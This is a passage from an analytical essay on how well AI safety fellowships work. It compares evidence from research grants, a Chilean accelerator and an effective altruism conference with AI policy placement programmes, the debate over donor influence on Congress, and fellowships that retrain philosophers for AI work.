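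This isn't a cut-off design, and the organisations may have picked the better finalists. Difference-in-differences removes any gap between the groups that stays constant over the years, such as one group always having been keener on government, but not a difference that appears at selection, for example if a finalist had just accepted a better offer elsewhere. The estimate has also changed since The People Lab's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), from the same Harvard group, which gave an interim figure of 44 points, although that figure may have covered different years.

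Linos doesn't think motivation explains the result, since the finalists were motivated too. She told Harvard Kennedy School that "the problem isn't motivation; it's access." Federal hiring takes 98 days on average, and a fellowship lets people skip much of the process. Fellows do a government job for a year or two, and some agencies can then hire them directly. The finding is therefore most relevant to the Horizon Fellowship, and perhaps to companies that recruit from their own fellowships. A graduate of an independent research programme still has to apply for jobs like everyone else. The study didn't look at who would have done the fellows' jobs without them.

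### Research grants and the cost of rejection

The Dutch national research council gives early-career grants of €250,000 strictly in order of reviewers' scores. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
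| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. But winning had no measurable effect on their publications or citations.

An AI safety fellowship could work the same way. MATS alumni mentioned a stronger CV almost as often as better skills, and a stronger CV could win someone a job without making them better at it. Anyone evaluating MATS should therefore try to judge the quality of people's later work as well as count jobs. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found a similar pattern overall, in which people who won funding had more research income but their output did not otherwise differ. However, women who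 won funding gained more citations than women who didn't.

The Dutch gap also partly reflects the effect of rejection, as many losers stopped applying even though they had stayed in academia and in the country. If narrow losers had applied as often as winners but succeeded at their own usual rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. Without the early grants, nobody would have been discouraged in this way. Comparing fellows with near-misses therefore overstates a programme's benefit if rejection puts people off, as it seems to have done with some MATS applicants. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came.

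A later study found a much smaller effect. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science...* summarises an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. Overall, 26% of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of losers. Among the 1,699 applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the 11-point gap came from who was selected, and 1,699 people were too few to measure the rest well. The researchers still conclude from a model of all the applications that winning helps, mainly because winners apply again more often.

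The results can also depend on how long a study follows people. The Dutch winners' lead grew from about €40,000 after four years to €180,000 after eight. *Early-career setback and future career impact* followed applicants for US biomedical grants. Those who narrowly missed a grant received $290,000 less federal health research money than narrow winners over the first five years, but about the same over the next five.

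Near-misses in that study who kept competing also did better research than the winners. According to RoRI, this kind of result is probably a selection effect, because people who lose the first time are more likely to try again if their work is going well. An evaluation of MATS would have the same problem if it compared publications only among people still in AI safety.

### Money with and without training

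Start-Up Chile, a government programme for new companies, gave out money and training separately. In each round, about 100 companies each received roughly $40,000 and office space for six months. Those that did well in a later pitching competition, perhaps 15 or 20 per round, also entered a training scheme, which the researchers who studied it call the entrepreneurship school. Their founders met monthly for half an hour with staff, other founders and industry experts, who held them to their own goals. They also got publicity and introductions to prominent visitors.

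*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) used a cut-off at each stage. Companies that received the money were 5.6 percentage points more likely to raise capital later than those that didn't, but the comparison near the cut-off found no clear effect on fundraising, growth or survival. This is only weak evidence that money alone has no effect, because passing the cut-off raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points, and the estimates varied a lot with the method.

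The school did much better. Among companies near its cut-off, it raised the chance of finding more capital by 21 percentage points, and average staff rose from 0.9 to 1.8. It had no effect on whether companies survived. Only 59 companies in the data attended the school, and the fundraising result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Removing a single company could weaken it further. Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board during the research.

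If the result carries over to AI safety, a supervised fellowship should do more for a newcomer than a grant to study alone. But the companies in the school also received the money, and being chosen may have impressed investors regardless of what happened in the meetings. The same doubt applies to MATS, which gives fellows a mentor, a stipend and a well-known name on their CV all at once.

### A conference with no measurable effect

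The study closest to AI safety's own programmes is *Case control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural...* (Fodor and Tidmarsh, 2024). It surveyed people shortly before an effective altruism conference in Melbourne and again six months later. Fodor and Tidmarsh were on the conference's organising committee, so they had some reason to hope for a good result. Their comparison group came mostly from a mailing list and social media.

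The surveys used 20 numerical measures of donations, friends in the movement, volunteering, job applications and views on causes. The only significant difference was in donations, which fell in the comparison group. The researchers attributed this mainly to a few large donors who give once a year and had given just before the first survey.

Only 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees completed both surveys. A reader calculated that if the true differences were the size observed, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting them, and that it would have needed around 200 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%. Fodor and Tidmarsh argued that their survey could detect real effects because it had picked up differences between the groups at the start. But some of those differences were large. Attendees had 13 friends in the movement on average, compared with five for non-attendees, and a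 survey can detect a gap that size and still miss a modest change over six months.

The groups also had different starting points, which further weakens the comparison, since attendees who were already deeply involved had less room to increase their involvement. The conference's central organisers replied that they aim for attendees to change their plans, for example by finding a new job or collaborator, and that much of the value comes from a few cases. If one attendee in ten had changed career, the 38 respondents would have included about four who did.

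Even so, the study took about 4,000 Australian dollars and 100 hours of work. Most AI safety programmes could manage that, and repeating the study over several cohorts would fix its worst problem.

### Could programmes admit people at random?

A randomised trial would avoid most of these difficulties. One reader of the audit, drawing on experience in global health, suggested that MATS identify its best applicants for one cohort and choose among them by lottery. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who decide whom to supervise, and that the best ones only want to work with the strongest applicants. He thinks good mentors are scarcer than good fellows, so wasting their time could be a serious loss. He also expects AI to match human abilities within a few years, which makes every cohort important, and says MATS's main results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

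Thomas-Walters replied that Kidd's urgency is a reason to use old records, because then no mentor has to take anyone they didn't choose. Using old records also avoids the delay, because the 18 months have already passed for the 2022 to 2024 cohorts.

Kidd also argued that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety careers faster, not to recruit people who would never have entered the field. Evaluators can use a comparison group to measure that too. If 100 fellows start work six months earlier on average than similar near-misses, the field gains 50 years of work, even if every near-miss eventually enters it. Evaluators would need to record when each person started, because they might find no difference if they checked only once, after two years.

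The case for a lottery is stronger than Kidd suggests if it covers only the last few places. Each mentor could approve more candidates than they have room for, and MATS could choose at random among those the mentor finds hard to rank. No mentor would have to supervise someone they hadn't approved. If MATS filled 40 places per cohort this way from 80 candidates, two cohorts would produce 80 people admitted and 80 turned away, almost enough to detect a 20-point effect. A cut-off design would need about four times as many people.

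Some research funders already draw lots among applications close to the funding cutoff. Losing a draw may still feel unfair to someone at a critical point in their career. One commenter suggested explaining the rules in advance and giving the losers a certificate showing that they had qualified. This might also reduce the discouragement that followed rejection in the Netherlands.

Random assignment is harder at a conference. An attendee in Melbourne pointed out that randomly excluding 30 accepted people could remove speakers and volunteers. Fodor and Tidmarsh's team preferred to compare attendees with people who were accepted but couldn't come, though a single conference has too few such people.

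### If a few people matter most

A lottery for the last places and a cut-off study both measure the effect on borderline applicants. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good objected that a camp for 15 people is really for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. In the commenter's experience, applicants who barely got in never turned out to be among the best.

Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The companies in Chile fit this view. Near the cut-off, the school's estimated effect on fundraising was more than twice the simple difference between companies that attended and those that didn't. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee think the strongest companies had less to gain because they already had skills and contacts, or could get them elsewhere. Thomas-Walters also accepts that a funder can use a cut-off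 study to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but that such a study is less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

Her reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If an exceptional researcher achieves 20 times as much as a typical one, a programme that raises their chance of entering the field by 5 percentage points does as much good as one that adds a typical researcher for certain, and no cut-off study would detect that. But early judgements of researchers are so unreliable that some future exceptional researchers must be among the borderline applicants, including the rejected ones.

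Even larger samples won't show whether fellowships affect the rarest outcomes. If 2% of fellows and 1% of near-misses found an organisation, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect the difference, which is about as many as will finish research fellowships in 2026. Evaluators would have to investigate founders one at a time. For example, they could ask Marius Hobbhahn's co-founders and first funders separately whether Apollo Research depended on MATS. They could also look for people MATS turned down who started an organisation anyway.

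## Programmes that prepare policy staff

Most AI safety fellowships train researchers, who often finish with a paper. People who join a Senate office or a federal agency write memos, brief their bosses and prepare hearings, and little of this work carries their names. So the programmes that train them can't say much in public about what their fellows achieved, and mostly report where the fellows went next.

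### What the work demands

A policy adviser has to know which agency or committee can act on a problem, when a proposal has a chance, and when to accept only part of it. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on five earlier posts to list the skills advisers need. They include explaining technical matters to non-technical people, usually in a short memo, and working with people from both parties. Few jobs need every skill on the list, but some call for deep knowledge of one subject, such as AI hardware or the Chinese AI industry.

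Much of what policy staff need to know is hard to learn from reading, so employers often expect an internship in government. Hiring managers interviewed in late 2025 complained that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought experience inside a policy process was far more useful than a policy project done alone, although only a minority of the interviews were about governance jobs.

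Work on US policy usually means living in Washington, and work on EU policy means living in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. A foreign researcher can join a mentor's project through SPAR from anywhere, but can't work for a senator through most of the programmes below, however skilled they are.

Żurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in the AI safety community that prepare people for governance and policy, and guesses that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year, perhaps a quarter as many as finish research fellowships. But in Żurek's analysis of job advertisements, research skills appeared less than twice as often as policy skills. The comparison is rough, because some research jobs are in policy research, but it suggests that the field trains too few people for policy relative to research. At least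 a few policy fellowships also admitted fewer people than they had room for despite plenty of applications, either because suitable applicants are scarce or because the programmes are too strict.

There is little public information about what policy employers want. The most thorough source Żurek found is a survey that Sam Clarke published in 2023. Think tanks, non-profits and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop a useful research agenda, including work on specific policies, and some company teams wanted people to help implement policies. Newer, unpublished data point to a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and the policy. A research fellowship suits the 2023 needs fairly well, but a three-month programme cannot produce an experienced political operator.

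### Placing technologists in government

The Horizon Fellowship began with a hiring problem that Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot faced in 2019 while recruiting for a Washington think tank. He met many people who understood AI but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was "really risky", he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023), and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought government was losing good people as a result, and there were few programmes he could send them to.

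Applicants to Horizon answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. Horizon asks for expertise in a technology, which can come from self-study, but does not ask for policy experience, according to its latest call for applicants, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The part-time training ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet people who work in technology policy. In April and May they choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers. Horizon then pays their salaries from donations, while the host office directs their work.

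TechCongress works only with Congress and has placed nearly 140 people since 2015. Its applicants write two essays and a policy memo. According to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*, technical reviewers score these without seeing names and look for motivation, qualifications and an ability to explain technology. Interviews of 20 and 45 minutes follow.

TechCongress fellows train full-time in Washington for three weeks. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* lists workshops on floor procedure, committee jurisdiction, memo writing and oversight letters, followed by visits to universities, campaign groups and technology companies. In 2026 fellows also learned how to plan a committee hearing, and alumni presented their own work on data privacy and on making companies accountable for algorithms. After training, fellows have about three weeks to find a congressional office to work in.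 They split equally between Democratic and Republican offices.

| Programme, 2027 cohort | Experience required | Training before placement | Length | Annual rate of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow | Usually under 3 years, no PhD | Part-time and remote, January to March | 6 months, at a think tank | $78,000 |
| Horizon, fellow | 3 years or a PhD | The same | 12 months, with a possible second term | $130,000 |
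| Horizon, senior fellow | Usually 12 years | The same | 12 months, with a possible second term | $190,000 or more |
| TechCongress, early career | 2–6 years, counting graduate study | Full-time in Washington, 3 weeks | January to October, including training | $78,000 |
| TechCongress, mid-career | 8 years | The same | January to December, including training | – |

TechCongress has become less strict about who counts as a technologist. In its first few years, it looked for people with scientific or engineering backgrounds. As technology began to affect housing and healthcare policy, it started admitting journalists, geneticists and economists, and found that congressional offices were keen to have them. It accepts only US citizens and people eligible for DACA, a scheme for some immigrants who arrived as children.

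Horizon's Career Accelerator is a separate programme for people who aren't ready for a full-time placement or can't take one. It is part-time and runs online from September to May. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes it as suitable for, among others, a professor who wants to do policy projects alongside research, or someone who needs money and contacts for the 3 to 12 months it takes to change careers.

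### What happens to the fellows

Almost all fellows find a host. Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100%, and TechCongress states that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement. TechCongress counted 16 fellows at its January 2026 orientation, but its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 placements. Finding a host is a weak test of a fellow's ability because the host doesn't pay the salary.

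Fellows' later jobs are better evidence. Over 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, another third go to think tanks and other non-profits, and the rest return to industry in jobs that involve more policy. Horizon looks much more successful only because its figure also counts policy jobs outside government, and by that standard TechCongress might also reach 90%. TechCongress had placed over 130 fellows by the end of 2025 and reported that 35 of them, or about one in four, had become full-time congressional staff.

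Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, found in its assessment *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who had completed the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. All the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge considered it too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence. That effect is hard to measure because Zwetsloot looks for applicants who would accept government pay long after the fellowship ends. The Harvard study of public service fellowships suggests that placements do keep people in government, but Horizon has not published a comparison of its fellows with its other finalists.

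A Horizon fellow on the standard track costs at least $150,000 a year in salary and stipends, three times the $50,000 assumed in the earlier break-even calculation. In return, the public gets a year of full-time work, which may justify much of the cost even if the fellow then leaves. One early fellow helped run the federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks, working in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

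During the fellowship, an office gains a free adviser without giving up a salaried post, so the fellow probably isn't keeping anyone else out of a job. The fellow may displace someone if the office later hires them permanently, since it could have hired someone else with that money. Congress may also come to rely on donors for expertise it should pay for itself. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellowships are too small to meet the need and that government should have this expertise on its permanent staff.

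### Research first

GovAI, a research institute that began at Yale in 2016, prepares people for policy work without first placing them in government. Its fellows in Washington spend three months on a research project of their choice, supervised by an expert. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* stresses practical relevance and contact with both parties. Applicants can be early in their careers or experienced professionals from related fields. According to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), some fellows extended work they had already begun, while others tried a subject new to them.

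The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank in Washington, also runs a three-month fellowship centred on a policy project. The Federation of American Scientists supports policy fellows who advise government from outside. Its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes fellows working on better ways to evaluate AI models for government use, stronger protections against biological threats, and the workforce that AI safety will need.

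Talos prepares people for EU policy work through research-style training and placements. Fellows take a part-time online course, meet policymakers in Brussels, and can then spend several months at a host organisation, typically a think tank. In a donation appeal, Talos counted 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) as having gone on to relevant work. It had an incentive to count generously because it was asking for money, and some of the 58 would have found such work without the programme. Still, Talos published its total number of alumni alongside its successes, which many larger programmes don't do.

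If the organiser can arrange the visa, these programmes can take people whom Horizon and TechCongress would have to turn away, such as a French lawyer who wants to study American AI policy. Fellows also finish with written work they can show employers. But a GovAI fellow who later joins a Senate office will still have to learn how a committee's staff decide which bills to take up, because three months of research in Washington won't teach that.

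### Teaching people who already have the job

A cheaper approach is to teach officials about AI. In summer 2026 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, ran its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, a course for congressional policy staff that met for two hours on six Thursday evenings. R Street openly describes the course as having a "market-oriented lens". The sessions covered subjects from cybersecurity to energy, and their themes included the benefits of competition and the danger of governments picking winners.

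Existing staff already know the procedures, have their boss's trust and can use what they learn immediately. Henry Manne's economics seminars for judges had the same advantage. Twelve hours of training might be enough for a staffer to ask a company good questions at a hearing, but it wouldn't be enough to judge whether the company had tested its model properly. An office would want a technologist for that.

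A technologist on the staff is more useful for such questions than a short course, but placements reach far fewer offices. TechCongress placed 15 people in 2026, in a Congress with 535 voting members. Horizon expected to place 35, some of them in agencies and think tanks. Most members therefore have no fellow from either programme, and one short course could reach more offices than a year's placements. But a trained staffer may leave within a year or two, and the office then has to train someone else.

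Researchers outside government can serve many offices at once, spend months on one problem, and publish an answer that the government dislikes. A fellow inside a Senate office can't easily do any of this, but can get a memo to the senator the same afternoon. Officials can ignore outside advice, and probably do so most often when nobody on their staff has the technical knowledge to see why it matters. Outside researchers may therefore have more influence once offices have some technical staff, and a funder that pays only for research could find that it has less influence than expected.

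Nobody has compared the three approaches directly. A researcher could choose a few recent AI bills and ask the staff who worked on them where each technical idea came from. Their memories would be imperfect, and former fellows might claim too much credit, but the answers would be more informative than the number of people each programme had trained.

### When the need comes suddenly

Governments sometimes need experts faster than these programmes can supply them. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and turned it into the first AI Safety Institute that November. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leung had previously worked at GovAI. In April 2024 the United States made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new institute, about a decade after MIRI's early workshops.

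None of the three could have come from a course that started after ChatGPT appeared. Governments could hire them because companies and small non-profits had employed people on these questions for years before governments took much interest. But all three were already doing related work, so other parts of the field lost some of what the institutes gained. Training more newcomers beforehand would have made the three easier to replace in their previous jobs.

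The US government ran short of staff again in 2026. In July, after a new generation of models raised fears about security, Horizon advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who could start in executive branch offices as soon as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and China studies among the suitable backgrounds. Applicants had to be US citizens, and Horizon preferred those who already had a security clearance.

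Someone who applied for the ordinary Horizon Fellowship that August would wait until summer 2027 to start work. The rapid scheme avoids the delay by skipping the training, so it has to recruit people who don't need any. It therefore pays most fellows $170,000 to over $200,000 and senior ones at least $250,000. In 2023 Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that a programme attracts people who wouldn't later accept a government salary. The senior rate is well above the ordinary federal pay scale. Paying that much makes sense in an emergency, but many of these fellows would have to take a large pay cut to stay.

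The preference for people with clearances also limits what training can do. Newcomers need a government agency or contractor to sponsor them for a clearance, so a programme could teach someone everything they need to know about AI security and still be unable to get them into some offices quickly. Former intelligence analysts and others who have held clearances may therefore be better recruits for a reserve of experts than graduates who know more about AI.

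Other needs, such as the need for auditors, are predictable. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires large developers of advanced AI to have independent audits every year from 2028. The auditors will presumably need to understand how companies test their models and recognise when the evidence for a safety claim is weak. None of the policy fellowships described here advertises itself as training for auditors, although ARENA teaches people to write tests for models.

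A standard Horizon fellow who starts a placement in summer 2027 would still be in its first year when the audit requirement begins, but a three-month course for auditors could run several times during 2027. Its organisers could ask audit firms how many people they expect to hire. The number is probably manageable, since only a few companies build the largest models. Independence will be harder to arrange, because many of the people with the most relevant experience work for the companies that need auditing or hope to work for them. Accountants and security testers from elsewhere could reduce the problem if their training starts soon enough.

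### Do donors gain too much influence?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Fortune). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies now. Many of Politico's interviewees considered the arrangement a conflict of interest.

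Open Philanthropy, which committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, was the first funder of the Horizon Fellowship. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the funder had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, teaches none to its fellows, and turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. He added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there.

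The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated the charge in 2025, this time focusing on export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. Horizon's profiles of its fellows mentioned two who had worked on them, one for a House committee and one for the agency that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

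Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon replied that it doesn't select fellows for their ideology and that their hosts decide what they work on. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

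The balance between the parties shows that Horizon isn't working for one of them, but it doesn't refute the charge about AI, because Republicans and Democrats could both be hearing from people with the same view of the technology. A donor can also have influence without giving instructions. If most applicants hear about a fellowship through AI safety groups, many will arrive already worried about the same risks, even if nobody asks their opinions during selection.

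However, the evidence that fellows changed any policy is weak. National security hawks also support export controls, and Banks may have wanted the bill before he had a fellow. Horizon lets offices and fellows choose each other, so a senator who worries about Chinese AI is likely to end up with a fellow who wants to work on it. The fellow's work would then match the senator's policy even if the fellow had not influenced it.

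The two versions of the charge are also in tension. In 2023 the complaint was that the fellows would spare AI companies from stricter rules, and in 2025 it was that they supported restrictions on chip sales that Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, opposed. They could both be true, since a donor might care about long-term risk and neglect present harms. Stretton's description of fellows as the industry's staffers doesn't fit Horizon well, though. Horizon accepts no corporate money, according to a profile on the funding website fundsforNGOs, although its donors include people who made their fortunes in technology.

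Outside groups have long paid for staff in Congress. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in the Senate. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) notes that they came from universities, federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google. Heinrich and Rounds were among the hosts, as Politico also reported. TechCongress has received $3.25 million from the Knight Foundation, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021), and Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists another $900,000.

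The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows who work in government, according to Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner. Fellows in Congress also have to follow House or Senate ethics rules. TechCongress mentions limits on gifts and on payments for speeches and articles, and warns that fellows may have to disclose their finances. It also requires them to sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest, including from consultancies, board positions or a partner's finances.

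These rules mainly prevent fellows from profiting personally. A fellow who owns shares in an AI company might break them, but one whose salary comes from a donor with strong views on AI could comply with every rule. A stricter system could require an office to disclose who pays a fellow whenever the fellow works on a bill. It could also keep fellows away from subjects in which their donors have an interest, as Stretton's criticism implies. That might bar Horizon's fellows from working on AI, the subject offices most want help with.

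Disclosure would be easier, but Horizon's funding shows its limits. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million. Another $14 million, nearly half the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors the filings don't name. The public therefore can't tell whether those donors share Moskovitz's concerns about AI, or whether some of the money is his.

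By September 2026 the argument had spread well beyond fellowships. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading "doom". Critics told Fortune that these attacks were a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

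The attacks are a practical problem for Horizon, which had been recruiting for that administration's offices two months earlier. An agency can stop hosting fellows whenever its leaders decide the funding is suspect, however good the fellows are. Programmes that depend on one group of donors are more exposed to this risk than TechCongress, whose known funders have less to do with the dispute over AI. Horizon said in 2023 that it needed a wide range of donors to survive financially, and it now also needs them to keep its access to government.

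## Programmes that bring philosophers into AI work

Programmes for philosophers take people who know ethics or decision theory and teach them how AI works, while the Horizon Fellowship mostly teaches people who understand a technology how government works.

AI developers need philosophers because engineers can't train or test a model properly until somebody has decided what it should do. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants its content recommendations to benefit users. If nobody defines "benefit" and the company measures time spent on the platform, content that leaves people angry or addicted will score well. Philosophers routinely work out what vague words like "benefit" and "harm" should cover.

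Developers also have to decide what a model should do when moral views conflict. Suppose a user wants help writing a comforting lie to a dying relative. The developers think there is a 60% chance that helping is mildly good (+2) and a 40% chance that it is seriously wrong (−10). If the model follows the more likely view, it helps. If it weights each score by its probability, the total is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8, and it refuses. The second method assumes that both moral views can be scored on the same scale, and philosophers disagree about whether they can.

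D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the areas where they think philosophers have most to contribute. These include ethics, supervising systems more capable than their designers, interpreting models' internal workings, and corrigibility, which means letting people correct a system or switch it off. Several of these areas depend on what counts as an agent, because researchers can't check whether a system's goals are safe without some idea of what it would mean for the system to have goals.

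### What a philosophy doctorate leaves out

Few philosophers learn to train or test a model during a doctorate. Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, keeps a list called *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026). One reader who was about to finish a PhD in AI ethics and governance commented there that most of the company jobs they saw required hands-on programming. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a nine-week summer programme that teaches graduate students in ethics and philosophy of science the basics of AI and computation.

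Philosophy journals are also slow. In May 2023, D'Alessandro posted a draft, *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (D'Alessandro, 2023), about whether AI would be safe if it followed deontological ethics, which forbids some acts even when they would have good results. A journal accepted the paper a year later, under the title *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024), and included it in a 2025 volume. A company choosing rules for a model in summer 2023 could have used only the draft.

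Finding a university job is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Lassiter (2026), in *AI in the philosophy job market*, searched the adverts on PhilJobs, the main job site for philosophy in the English-speaking world. The share that mentioned AI or a related term rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. Lassiter's checks suggest that about 11% of the adverts counted as AI jobs were misclassified, mostly in the early years, so the true rise may be slightly steeper. More than half the AI posts since 2015 have been junior.

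Jobs in the philosophy of AI have grown faster than the number of philosophers trained for them. Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026) puts the share of job ads asking for this expertise above 20% and predicts "a lot of weak appointments" because so few philosophers have it. An earlier post, Daily Nous' *The Demand for “AI & Philosophy” Hires & Expertise*, includes a report that top journals were asking someone with no experience of AI to review papers on it. If that is common, publication in a good journal is weaker evidence than usual that a philosopher understands the technology. Departments also tend to reward journal papers, so a philosopher who spends a month helping engineers write a better test may have little to show a hiring committee.

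### Seven months at the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit behind the QARY models, tried to retrain a group of philosophers in 2023. Its advertisement, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship*, offered a $60,000 grant and a $20,000 housing allowance for full-time work from 9 January to 4 August. The grant alone came to about $8,600 a month, a third more than MATS's current stipend. The Center also paid for travel, lunch and dinner.

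Doctoral students and anyone with a philosophy PhD could apply, and they needed no experience of AI. Applicants sent a writing sample and a personal statement. The Center interviewed some of them remotely and flew its chosen candidates to San Francisco for a weekend before the programme began.

The fellows attended seminars, reading groups and guest lectures, but mainly worked on their own research projects. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists speakers including the philosophers Peter Railton and Hilary Greaves, and DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah. The Center also had a team running experiments on AI models, so fellows could ask an engineer whether an argument fitted how real systems work. Halfway through, the fellows posted their drafts online for comment, as *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* explains. This let safety researchers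 raise objections long before a journal reached a decision.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) gives the results at the end of the year. The Center had advertised for eight philosophers and hosted a dozen, who produced 21 papers. They also started three workshops at leading philosophy conferences, two books, and a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* that received over 30 papers. The fellow Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini edited the issue with Dan Hendrycks, the Center's founder.

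The special issue is the best sign that the fellowship influenced people outside it. If most of the papers came from philosophers who had not been fellows, the call for papers reached more people than the fellowship did, at very little extra cost. Some contributors had probably already been writing about AI, like the applicants for the 2015 research grants.

The 21 papers are harder to judge. Many were still drafts when the Center counted them, though fellows had placed others in journals such as *Inquiry* and *AI & Society*. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000, which also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness and competition prizes. The whole grant comes to about $68,000 per paper, and the advertised pay for twelve people alone comes to about $46,000 per paper. Both figures leave out the workshops and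 books, and neither allows for papers the fellows would have written anyway.

Some of the fellows would have worked on AI without the Center. Kirk-Giannini had already turned partly to AI and ethics during graduate school, according to Rutgers University. The residency may have changed Nick Laskowski's direction more. He is a moral philosopher who, according to the MINT Lab's *Nick Laskowski*, started two projects on language models during the residency and has since been thinking about whether a machine could have a moral conscience.

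Most of the fellows who are easy to trace stayed in or near universities. Kirk-Giannini kept a post at Rutgers, and Laskowski is an assistant professor at Maryland. Elliott Thornley was supervising other people's projects by spring 2024. Robert Long, who also worked at the Center, now runs Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the welfare of AI systems. Fellows who went back to their old subjects would be harder to find, so we can't infer from these four how many of the dozen still work on AI.

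In the comments on *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety*, the organisers said they would be excited to run the programme again if it went well. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) was for scholars of economics, law and international relations, with political philosophy mentioned only as an adjacent field. It lasted three months and paid $25,000. The Center may have decided that it needed other disciplines more, or that the philosophy fellowship's seven months were too expensive.

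### Part-time projects

One reader of the 2022 announcement was interested but unsure about taking seven months off a doctorate. The organisers replied that fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. This requirement rules out many people who are trying to finish a thesis or keep a teaching job.

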